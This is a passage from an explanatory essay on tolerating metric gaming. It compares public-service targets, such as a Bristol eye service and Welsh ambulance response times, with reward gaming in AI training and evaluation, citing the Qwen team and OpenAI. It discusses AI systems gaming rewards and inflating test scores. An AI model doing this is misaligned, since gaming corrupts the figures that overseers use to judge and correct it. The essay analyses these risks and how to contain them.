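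These sums are harder to do when gaming causes rare but severe harm. Even thousands of prompt first appointments at the Bristol eye service would not have made up for patients losing their sight. In such cases, the rule-maker needs to protect the neglected work first, whatever the average benefit.

Tolerating gaming is riskier in AI training, because each time gaming succeeds, the model becomes more likely to do it again. A developer may have a good reason to leave an opportunity for gaming open, as the Qwen team did when it kept network access for honest work, but it then has to stop the gaming from earning rewards. Tolerating some gaming is safer in a test of a finished model, if the developer can estimate how much the gaming inflated the score and doesn't use the result for further training.

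A ministry could stop paying bonuses for a figure but still publish it. If Campbell is right that corruption grows with the use of an indicator, the figure might then become more reliable. But the honest effort that the bonus encouraged may disappear along with the gaming. The slow ambulance responses in Wales, which had no star ratings, suggest this risk.

Removing a reward doesn't remove what an AI system has already learned from it, so the developer may also have to clean the training data, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's goblins.

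Whoever decides to tolerate gaming may also benefit from the inflated figures, as ministers did from ambulance response times that nobody systematically checked. An outside auditor should therefore estimate how much gaming remains, and the rule-maker should publish that estimate beside the score.
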